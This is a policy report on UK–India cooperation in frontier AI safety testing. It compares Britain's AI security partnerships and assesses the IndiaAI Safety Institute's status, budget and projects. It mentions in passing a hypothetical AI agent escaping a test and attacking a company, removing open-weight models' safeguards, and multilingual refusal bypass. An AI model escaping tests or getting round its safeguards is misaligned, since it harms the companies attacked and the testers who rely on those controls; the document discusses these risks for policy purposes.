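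Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was in London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They promised regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and joint work on technical standards. They can share sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They are also "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Coordinated evaluations were new, but the wording on staff exchanges was weaker than in 2024. Governments that were already swapping staff would have little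 need to explore the idea, so the 2024 promise may have led to few exchanges.

The UK–Australia memorandum of 25 May 2026 covers information on frontier capabilities, good practice in evaluation, and research findings. It will also "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* states more firmly that the deal provides for exchanges, but the Australian summary of the memorandum's aims does not mention them. The Australian institute was still "being established" at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), so a country can evidently sign an agreement with the British institute before its own is fully set up.

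Britain and Germany agreed in June 2026 to share best practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and build skills through "exchanges of knowledge and expertise". The phrase, from the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, is broad and could cover secondments, video calls or other exchanges.

The Norwegian statement of November 2026 is weaker. The ministers "committed to explore" sharing testing practice and knowledge of what advanced models can do, and said the text creates no legal obligations. The business department coordinates the British side, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), although the Cabinet Office is responsible for the institute. If ministers follow this arrangement with India, the business department would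 deal with MeitY.

The institute also works with its counterparts in a network formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India is not a member, though the members planned to meet at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to the institute.

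Ten countries have taken part in the network's joint tests, according to Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*. One exercise evaluated models in different languages, and another tested whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyber-attacks. In July 2026 the members completed their first shared guide, which covers how to choose a benchmark, get the best performance out of a model and keep results comparable. Australia's new institute contributed to it within two months of the British memorandum, as the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes.

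### A scale of cooperation

These agreements use different words for similar things, but their contents suggest an unofficial scale of six steps. The first is regular dialogue and the last is access to unreleased models. Countries do not have to take the steps in order, and some forms of help, such as Canada's share of British computing power, fall outside the scale.

In the table, "practice" means there is a public record of the activity, "paper" means the governments have promised it, and "possible" means they have agreed only to explore or allow it. Each country's column covers only work between Britain and that country. Joint work through the network has its own column.

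| Step | United States | Canada | Australia | Germany | Norway | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular dialogue | Practice | Paper | Paper | Paper | Paper | Practice |
| 2. Exchange of information | Practice | Paper | Paper | Paper | Possible | Practice |
| 3. Shared methods and tools | Practice | Paper | Paper | Paper | Possible | Practice |
| 4. Staff exchange | Possible | Paper in 2024, possible in 2026 | Possible | Unclear | None found | None found |
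| 5. Coordinated tests | Practice | Possible | None found | None found | None found | Practice |
| 6. Access to unreleased models | Practice | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The table probably understates the lower steps, because officials rarely announce a phone call or a confidential briefing. Coordinated tests are easier to find, since the institutes usually want to publish the results. Four of the agreements mention staff exchange in some form, but no public record found so far shows anyone moving between the British institute and a foreign one.

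Only the United States has tested models jointly with the institute before their release, and the two joint tests on the institute's blog both date from late 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI provided access to the models and could have refused. Australia went directly to a developer and signed its own memorandum with Anthropic. According to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*, the memorandum covers joint safety evaluations and insights into what the company's models can do.

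## Has frontier testing reached Indian institutions?

The UK AI Security Institute publishes results and free software that anyone can use, and there is no public sign that Indian institutions get anything more from it. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no agreement between the British institute and an Indian one like those with Canada and Australia. The searches did not include the two institutes' own websites or separate queries about visits, training and shared tools, so they could have missed such contact.

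The obvious Indian partner would be the IndiaAI Safety Institute, but official accounts conflict on whether it exists.

### Does the IndiaAI Safety Institute exist?

In December 2024 the Indian government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that it had asked companies, academics, civil society and international bodies how an AI safety institute should work. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, announced the institute at the end of January 2025. At the same time he announced more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and invited proposals for Indian foundation models, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

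The Indian institute has a "hub and spoke" design. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and the spokes are universities, research bodies and companies that take on projects. The UK AI Security Institute employs its own testers, whereas the Indian hub could operate with a few officials who choose projects and collect the results. A British tester who wanted to compare methods with an Indian counterpart might find one more easily at a university than at the hub.

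The government said in a written reply in 2025 that India "has established" the institute to coordinate work on responsible AI, according to The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*. But Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* reports that officials had also invited expressions of interest in setting it up, which suggests that much remained to be done.

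The government still seems not to have formally constituted the institute by October 2026, twenty months after announcing it. Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, told a conference in Delhi that the mission had 13 safety projects and intended to add more after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The quoted phrase is the newspaper's and may not be exactly what Shrivastava said.

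Six days earlier, the Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The headline alone is weak evidence, because its author might have known about the existing institute and considered it inadequate. Shrivastava's account is stronger evidence, because an official who helps run the programme would normally want to present the institute as operating.

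These statements are compatible if the institute is so far mainly a name for a group of research projects rather than a separate organisation. The Joint Centre for AI may be in a similar position. This need not prevent cooperation, since Australia signed its memorandum with Britain while its own institute was still being set up.

### What are the Indian projects about?

The IndiaAI Mission chose eight projects in its first round, on subjects including bias, privacy and algorithm auditing. The second round added deepfakes, risk assessment and tools for stress-testing AI systems, and drew more than 400 applications, according to Storyboard18. If the other five of Shrivastava's 13 projects came from that round, about one application in eighty succeeded.

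Most of this work is on responsible AI, but some of it could be useful to frontier testers. The table's last column is a judgement based on the projects' subjects, not their results.

| Subject | What a project might produce | Use in frontier testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | A way to make a lending model treat applicants more fairly | Little |
| Watermarking and deepfake detection | A hidden mark in AI-made videos, or software that recognises them | Little |
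| Privacy tools and synthetic data | Artificial patient records that a hospital can share safely | Little |
| Explainable AI | An account of why a model flagged a scan | Some |
| Risk assessment | A method for deciding which failures matter most | Some |
| Machine unlearning | A way to make a trained model forget chosen information | Considerable |
| Stress-testing tools | Software that looks for inputs that make a system fail | Considerable, if it works on the most capable models |

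Machine unlearning is probably the best subject for a joint project. A hospital might use it to make a model forget a patient who has withdrawn consent, without retraining the model from scratch. A frontier developer could use the same technique to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens. In both cases, someone has to check that the information is gone and that a little further training doesn't bring it back. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar weakness in its study of protein models, so its researchers could help an Indian team working on unlearning.

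None of the projects has a frontier model as its stated subject, and no published test of one by the IndiaAI Safety Institute has turned up. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told the October conference that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard set of questions or tasks for measuring how safe a model is. He may have overlooked a small benchmark from one university. But he spoke at the same event as one of the officials responsible for the projects, and Business Standard does not report anyone naming an Indian benchmark in reply.

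### How much money and how many people does it have?

Two searches found no figure for the institute's staff, and it does not seem to have a published budget of its own. The best guide is the budget for Safe and Trusted AI, the part of the IndiaAI Mission to which the institute belongs. That budget is ₹20.46 crore (₹204.6 million, or less than £2 million at recent exchange rates) over five years, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to the Indian parliament.

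The safety money is about 0.2% of the mission's total budget of ₹10,371.92 crore. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies, and more than two hundred times as much for computing. If the 13 projects shared the safety money equally, each would get about ₹1.6 crore (less than £150,000), and nothing would be left for the hub. That could pay for a small university team for a while, but hardly for a national testing body.

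The government may have moved money between parts of the mission since it drew up this budget. It would have plenty to move, because the mission as a whole has spent much less than planned. The mission spent only ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25. Its 2025–26 budget fell during the year from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), a summary by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre. The mission has ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if it spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of its five-year budget in three years.

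### The six steps between Britain and India

The table applies the scale used for Britain's other partners. The middle column covers only direct work between the two institutes.

| Step | British and Indian institutes | Nearest thing on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular dialogue | None found | Ministers and National Security Advisers discuss technology |
| 2. Exchange of information | None found | Britain publishes many of its results |
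| 3. Shared methods and tools | None found | Inspect is free to download |
| 4. Staff exchange | None found | None |
| 5. Coordinated tests | None found | None |
| 6. Access to unreleased models | None found | India's talks with Anthropic and the US government |

Britain and India often discuss technology at a high level. In April 2026, Narayan told MPs that Jonathan Powell, the British National Security Adviser, had recently visited Delhi to agree the TSI's next phase with Ajit Doval, according to The Pioneer's *India-UK tech pact to secure supply chains*. Powell and Doval set the initiative's priorities, so they could add frontier testing. We found no published account of the next phase that mentions it. Free Press Journal's *India-UK Bilateral Talks* (2026) reports that Jitendra Singh raised both AI and cybersecurity in talks with Jonathan Reynolds in October, but cybersecurity covers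 much more than testing how well a model can hack.

India has also joined international discussions about frontier risks, signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and supporting a ministerial statement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). More than twenty countries in Seoul affirmed that AI safety institutes could strengthen international cooperation on AI risks. Both governments have therefore accepted the general idea of working together on these risks, but multilateral declarations don't themselves put British and Indian testers in contact.

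No public record found so far shows Indian officials seeing information that the British institute doesn't publish. Confidential briefings would probably leave no public record, so this kind of access is particularly hard to judge.

India could offer information too. Indian organisations must already report cyber incidents to the authorities, including cases in which an AI agent does something it was not supposed to do. IT ministry sources said in September 2026 that they were tightening the deadlines and content requirements for these reports, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). If an agent escaped a test in London and attacked a company in Bengaluru, British testers might learn from the Indian report how it got in. There is no sign so far that the two countries have agreed to exchange such reports.

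Anyone in India can download Inspect, the British institute's testing software, without the institute knowing. Some Indian researchers may well use it already, in which case British methods have reached India without any cooperation between the institutes. But the software alone is not enough to measure whether a model can help make a weapon, because the institute shares the details of its most dangerous tests only with chosen partners.

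There is no known secondment, training programme or joint test involving the two institutes. They might have worked together through the international measurement network that Britain coordinates, but India is not a member, and no record found so far shows Indian testers working with British ones in the network's joint exercises. India's absence is a pity, because one exercise tested models in different languages, and the Indian institute's stated purpose includes research on the country's linguistic diversity.

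In April 2026 India tried to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. About 40 companies had access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme, and none was thought to be Indian, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, said the IT ministry was talking to the US administration, Anthropic and organisations already testing the model.

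The UK AI Security Institute was one of the organisations that tested Mythos that month, so the ministry may have contacted it. Nothing found so far confirms this, and the ministry's correspondence would be the place to look. Such contact would be the closest known between the institute and the Indian government over a particular model.

Even if these talks had succeeded, India would not necessarily have had the same access as the British testers. A company might use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in its own software, but a tester also needs to know what the model can do with its safeguards off. In late April, Indian officials were still working on the practical arrangements. In October, Shrivastava was still describing Mythos as a reason for proper regulation.

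### What did Britain bring to the Delhi summit?

The two institutes had a good opportunity to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which followed the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The members of the measurement network had planned to gather there, so testers from the British institute were probably in Delhi that week, but it is not clear whether they met anyone from its Indian counterpart.

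The British delegation's official programme was mostly about growth and development. David Lammy, by then Deputy Prime Minister, and Narayan went to argue that AI could create jobs, speed up medical diagnosis and improve public services, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026). Narayan also planned to visit IIT Delhi and Bengaluru to see British and Indian technology projects. The announcement mentions joint research on batteries, telecoms and genomic medicine. Lammy spoke of "baking in" safety standards, but the announcement does not mention the AI Security Institute or testing frontier models.

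Britain announced three new projects under AI for Development, a programme to which it has contributed £58 million overall. Two were for Africa: a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages and a computing centre at the University of Cape Town. The third, the Asian AI4D Observatory, is relevant to India because it will support responsible AI and its governance across South and Southeast Asia. It is meant to protect people's rights and safeguard marginalised groups as companies and governments adopt AI. These aims are closer to the TSI's 2024 promises on bias than to the AI Security Institute's work. The announcement gives no separate budget for the observatory and names no Indian institution that will take part.

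### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute did feature in British announcements by the end of the summit. On 20 February Lammy and Narayan announced new money for its Alignment Project, which funds research on making advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. The project now had more than £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and a second round was due to open that summer.

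None of the 14 funders named in the announcement is Indian. They include the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which joined three months before the two countries signed their memorandum. The rest are mainly technology companies, charities and British public funders. The announcement also lists seven advisory board members, all of whom work for North American universities or research organisations, or for Google DeepMind.

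It is less clear whether any of the money went to India, because the announcement names neither the eight countries nor the researchers. The Alignment Project's list of grants would show whether any recipients are in India.

Besides money, grant recipients can get computing power and regular advice from the institute's scientists, so an Indian team might learn a good deal about how the institute works. But alignment research is different from frontier testing. A researcher in Mumbai might prove a theorem about when an AI system will tell the truth, or find a better way to train one, without measuring what an unreleased model can do. Indian grantees would mean that British AI safety research has reached India, but not necessarily that frontier testing has.

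### What do the two governments want now?

Shrivastava argued in October that the United States and China should not write international AI safety rules alone, and that India and other countries should be consulted. Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, but the IT ministry has since delayed it, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This suggests that frontier models now affect the timing of Indian policy, even if India does not yet have an institute that tests them.

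The latest British position comes from Narayan's visit to Delhi in December 2026. In an interview on 3 December, he listed AI security as a third priority for the partnership, after semiconductors and AI adoption. According to Webindia123, he thought that trust between the two countries would let them "do a lot more together". He did not mention any current or planned project between the British and Indian institutes, although the interview would have been a good place to do so. The Cabinet Office announcement issued that day was about business pilots and a student hackathon.

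"AI security" could mean several things, including frontier testing, protecting AI systems from attack and defending networks against hackers who use AI. Narayan is responsible for the AI Security Institute, so he probably did not mean to exclude its work. But his most specific suggestion on security was that the two countries could work together on post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. He called it a shared interest, and Britain has accelerated its own move to it.

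Narayan also wants to involve India in a British plan for the G20 group of large economies. Britain hopes that the group will agree on technical standards to enforce limits on AI and keep humans in control, and Narayan said that Britain and India could "lead the way" in building support for them. Such a standard might specify how many attempts a model gets at a hacking test, whether its safeguards are on, and what result should make a developer delay a release. The measurement network has already written a guide to some of these questions without India. As a G20 member, India could take part from the start, but it would need people with experience of testing advanced models to judge the proposed standards.

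## What explains how far cooperation on AI safety has gone?

Neither government seems to have said publicly why the British and Indian institutes have no known joint work, so any explanation is an inference from their actions. The two governments may worry about different dangers, or India may lack a team that could do the work. Britain may not be free to share what it learns. Officials may have designed the TSI for other tasks, or Britain may be more interested in trade with India than in testing. Several explanations could be true at once. One way to test them is to check whether they would also apply to Australia, which reached an agreement with the British institute in May 2026.

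### Two ideas of AI safety

The Indian government's view is clearest in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee that MeitY appointed. The committee adopted seven principles, including fairness, accountability, safety and "Innovation over Restraint", which puts responsible innovation before caution when other things are equal. The committee wanted existing regulators to govern the uses of AI and saw no need for a separate AI law. For example, the central bank might deal with an unfair lending program, but nobody would have to approve the general-purpose model behind it.

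The committee also wanted India to have its own method of assessing risk, reflecting "real-world evidence of harm". There is plenty of such evidence for deepfakes and biased algorithms but much less for a model that might one day help someone make a weapon, so this approach tends to give frontier risks lower priority.

India has good reasons for its emphasis. Hundreds of millions of Indians communicate mainly in regional languages, and a medical chatbot that works well only in English could fail most patients. S. Krishnan, the top official at MeitY, wrote in a foreword to the guidelines that a few global players hold the computing power, data and models. Being shut out of AI is therefore also a danger for India.

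These concerns also gave India a diplomatic role. Rai, a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India, wrote in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the earlier AI summits concentrated on safety and frontier risks, whereas India chose the theme "AI for All" and emphasised farming, healthcare and education. Rai thought this focus on developing countries had given India "a distinctive diplomatic niche". India would have had less of a niche if it had continued the discussion that Britain began at Bletchley.

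Some Indian analysts think their country is neglecting the extreme risks of AI. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), of the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, report that Indian AI scholars often see talk of these risks as a distraction from access, affordability and control over data. The three analysts call this argument valid but reply that India is especially exposed to terrorism. A group that once had to smuggle people and weapons across the border could use AI to help design a pathogen, which would spread quickly in crowded cities and overwhelm rural health services.

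They overstate part of this case, because someone with a design for a pathogen would still have to make it and release it. The cyber threat is less speculative after the Zero Energy test, and Indian companies face it as much as British ones do.

The Indian government now recognises both kinds of danger, though not always in the same document. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of AI risks. Two months later, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer, also covered cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and threats to national security. India therefore differs from Britain mainly in its priorities. That helps explain why the TSI's founding text covered bias at length and frontier testing not at all, but it is a weaker explanation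 for the lack of contact in 2026.

In early 2025, Britain removed bias from its AI institute's remit about two weeks after India announced an institute whose first projects included work on bias. The timing was unlucky, since an Indian team working on fair lending would have found few counterparts at the British institute.

Despite their different ideas of safety, the two institutes could still work together on testing models in different languages. A model might refuse to write malicious code when asked in English but agree when asked in Marathi. Checking this would be frontier testing, and it would require people who speak Marathi. *India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) reports that thirteen companies joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the February summit, and Rai reports that the summit encouraged companies to take part in multilingual evaluations.

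### Does India have a team that could do the testing?

Indian analysts were debating a national AI safety institute before the TSI began. In June 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj 2024) argued that one would give the government expertise and keep India involved in international discussions. It added that being able to test AI in India could help companies sell abroad and reduce the pressure for burdensome regulation.

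The United States had put its AI safety institute inside a standards body, and Singapore had given the job to an existing university centre, so India did not have to copy Britain. By September the discussion had moved to what an Indian institute might look like, which was the subject of a Carnegie essay based on discussions with people who favoured a "safety first" approach.

Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued for a hub with many partners. It said the institute should advise policymakers as well as test systems, and should address harms specific to India's "diverse social, linguistic, and cultural fabric". A hub with many partners is a sensible design for that purpose, because a university in Chennai will know more than an office in Delhi about how a chatbot fails in Tamil.

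The design is less suitable for sensitive tests. Before sharing a method for bypassing a model's safeguards, Britain would want to know who could see it, which computers would hold it and who would be responsible if it leaked. Those questions are hard to answer for a changing group of universities, with their students and visiting researchers. But India could solve this without abandoning the design, by choosing one partner for the sensitive work and giving it a secure laboratory. Singapore's institute, for example, is a single university centre.

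A lack of expertise at the hub would be harder to fix. ThePrint's *India's AI Mission is flying blind without technocrats*, an opinion piece, argues that other countries keep technical judgement "inside the institution" and that India is worse off for not doing so. The piece is about the IndiaAI Mission as a whole, which houses the safety institute. Even if universities run the tests, somebody at the hub has to notice when a model got a low score only because the testers set it up badly.

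The government has given the institute a demanding list of tasks. According to the February explainer, the committee wanted it to do research, draft standards, develop testing methods and benchmarks, and work with international bodies. The committee asked for "adequate resources" for this work, but the mission's small safety budget hardly provides them.

Limited capacity is therefore a good explanation for the absence of joint tests, but not for the absence of regular calls or a training course, which a new institute needs more than an established one does. Britain has also helped new institutes before. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British assistance.

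The British institute's own capacity may also matter. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn it against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. Every new partnership takes up some of their time, so the institute may prefer partners that can already contribute.

### Is Britain free to share?

Britain's dependence on American developers became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked them to withhold new models from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. A US official explained that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

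If the United States takes this approach with Britain, one of its closest partners, it would probably object to Britain passing unreleased models or confidential results to a third country. Developers might object too, and the institute needs their goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

But access explains only the most ambitious forms of cooperation. India can learn to run cyber tests without unreleased models by practising on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

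An Indian team could also try to remove an open-weight model's safeguards without asking the developer, or study such a model with British testers, as the American institute did with Kimi K3. So the dispute over access can't explain why there is no known joint work of this kind.

### Is the TSI's design to blame?

The two governments' decision to give AI to technology ministries rather than security officials probably doesn't explain the limits of their cooperation on AI safety, because those ministries were well placed to connect the two countries' institutes. Until July 2026, the British institute was part of DSIT, which ran the Strategic Tech Dialogue with MeitY. The IndiaAI Safety Institute belongs to a mission under MeitY. For almost eighteen months after India announced its institute, each ministry in the dialogue was therefore responsible for its own country's institute.

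The tasks the governments gave these ministries are a better explanation. Officials preparing for a six-monthly review would naturally work on what their governments had promised, which did not include frontier testing.

Even so, the governments could have added it, as they added AI to their telecoms work in 2025. They could also have signed a separate agreement, because Britain's memorandum with Australia does not depend on anything like the TSI.

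The division of work inside the Indian government may matter more. According to Waslekar and colleagues, MeitY makes AI policy in consultation with NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and with advice from the IT industry. They think India's National Security Council may have discussed AI privately, but they see no robust public debate on what AI means for national security. Ajit Doval helps set the TSI's priorities, but no Indian security body is known to have asked for British test results. British officials may not have met anyone in Delhi whose job required those results.

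### Has Britain become more interested in growth?

Much of British ministers' work with India on AI is commercial, including most of their programme at the Delhi summit. The Cabinet Office announced the December 2026 pilots as a way to "put AI to work". Some people outside the government see India similarly, including Brandon Lewis, a former Conservative minister, whose *India can help Britain get ahead on AI* (Lewis, 2026) recommends it as a source of engineers and a market for British inventions.

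Lewis cites a YouGov survey in which 46% of Indians thought current AI regulation was sufficient, compared with 8% of Britons. He considers this contrast "a source of strength rather than friction". The figures suggest an attractive market for AI companies, but also that Indian ministers face less public pressure than British ones to seek help with safety. Lewis does not speak for the government, though, so his article is weak evidence of its priorities.

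Britain remains interested in frontier risks in general. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published three weeks later, includes plans to develop these practices with industry and other governments. Britain also reached agreements on AI security with Australia, Germany, Canada and Norway that year.

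Britain seems to have pursued growth with India and security with other countries, at least until Narayan's remarks on AI security in December. The change of priorities is therefore too simple an explanation.

### What does Australia rule out?

Narayan signed the Australian memorandum in Canberra three months after attending the Delhi summit. Australia's institute was unfinished, so India's lack of a finished one can't have ruled out an agreement. The restrictions on access can't have ruled one out either, because the Australian Government's summary of the memorandum does not mention unreleased models.

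One of Australia's two advantages over India was its security relationship with Britain. The UK government referred to "key allies" when it announced the memorandum. Australia also belongs to Five Eyes, whose channels Britain and Canada plan to use for sensitive reports on AI. India has no such channel, which would make it harder to share details of a dangerous test.

Germany and Norway are not in Five Eyes either, though they are Britain's allies in NATO. But some kinds of cooperation don't require an alliance. Kenya, which is in neither Five Eyes nor NATO, belongs to the international measurement network that Britain coordinates.

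Australia's other advantage was that its officials already worked with the British institute, whereas Britain and India would have had to start a working relationship. Australia, nine other countries and the European Union signed the original plan for the network in Seoul in May 2024. India supported only the broader ministerial statement there, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj describe. Australia's institute had also joined the funders of Britain's Alignment Project before Australia and Britain signed their memorandum.

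India could have joined the network later, as Kenya did, but no public record found so far shows whether India asked to join or whether the members invited it.

Australia had both the alliance and the earlier contacts, so its experience does not show which mattered more. But it does suggest that India's main difficulty was not technical. The best explanation is that neither government made contact between the institutes a priority. India's limited capacity and Britain's limited freedom to share would become more serious obstacles if the two countries tried to go beyond basic cooperation.

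### What would analysts change?

The most detailed proposals for reforming the TSI come from Chaudhuri and colleagues, who wanted it to be more ambitious. Waslekar and colleagues wrote about Indian AI policy in general, but two of their ideas would affect any cooperation with Britain. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how each proposal would affect frontier testing.

| Proposal | Made by | Likely effect on frontier testing |
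|---|---|---|
| A strategic trade dialogue between senior officials | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Small, unless export rules delay the sharing of test material |
| Workshops to explain export controls | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Small, for the same reason |
| Two "catapults" in India, centres that help turn research into products | Chaudhuri and colleagues | None; they would cover semiconductors and biotechnology |
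| TSI fellowships and research grants | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Large, if model testers could apply |
| A start-up scheme with an annual summit and funded challenges | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Some, if a challenge covered testing tools |
| Closer links between the TSI and India's national missions | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Large, because the IndiaAI Mission hosts the safety institute |
| An AI security and foresight unit in the National Security Council | Waslekar and colleagues | Large |
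| Compulsory national security reports on Indian and imported AI models | Waslekar and colleagues | Large, but India would need many more testers |

Chaudhuri and colleagues do not mention model testing in any of their proposals, although one of the group, Tejas Bharadwaj, had argued for an Indian safety institute less than a year earlier. Even analysts who cared about AI safety seem to have viewed the TSI mainly as a way to build and sell technology.

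Fellowships would probably be the quickest way to change this. A few Indian researchers could spend a year at the British institute, work on open-weight models and take the methods home. They might not stay in public service for long, since organisations consulted by Chaudhuri and colleagues said that large technology companies recruit aggressively from the same pool. Visas could also be a problem.

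The proposed unit in the National Security Council would do more to build trust. Doval, who oversees the TSI for India, heads the council's secretariat, so he would have his own staff working on dangerous AI. British testers would gain a counterpart used to handling secrets, and universities could continue the research that doesn't require secrecy.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute could be an "honest broker" in AI safety research, because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. That might appeal to India, where a senior official has objected to the United States and China writing the rules alone. The subjects they recommend include how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Indian researchers could work on that with Britain without access to unreleased models.
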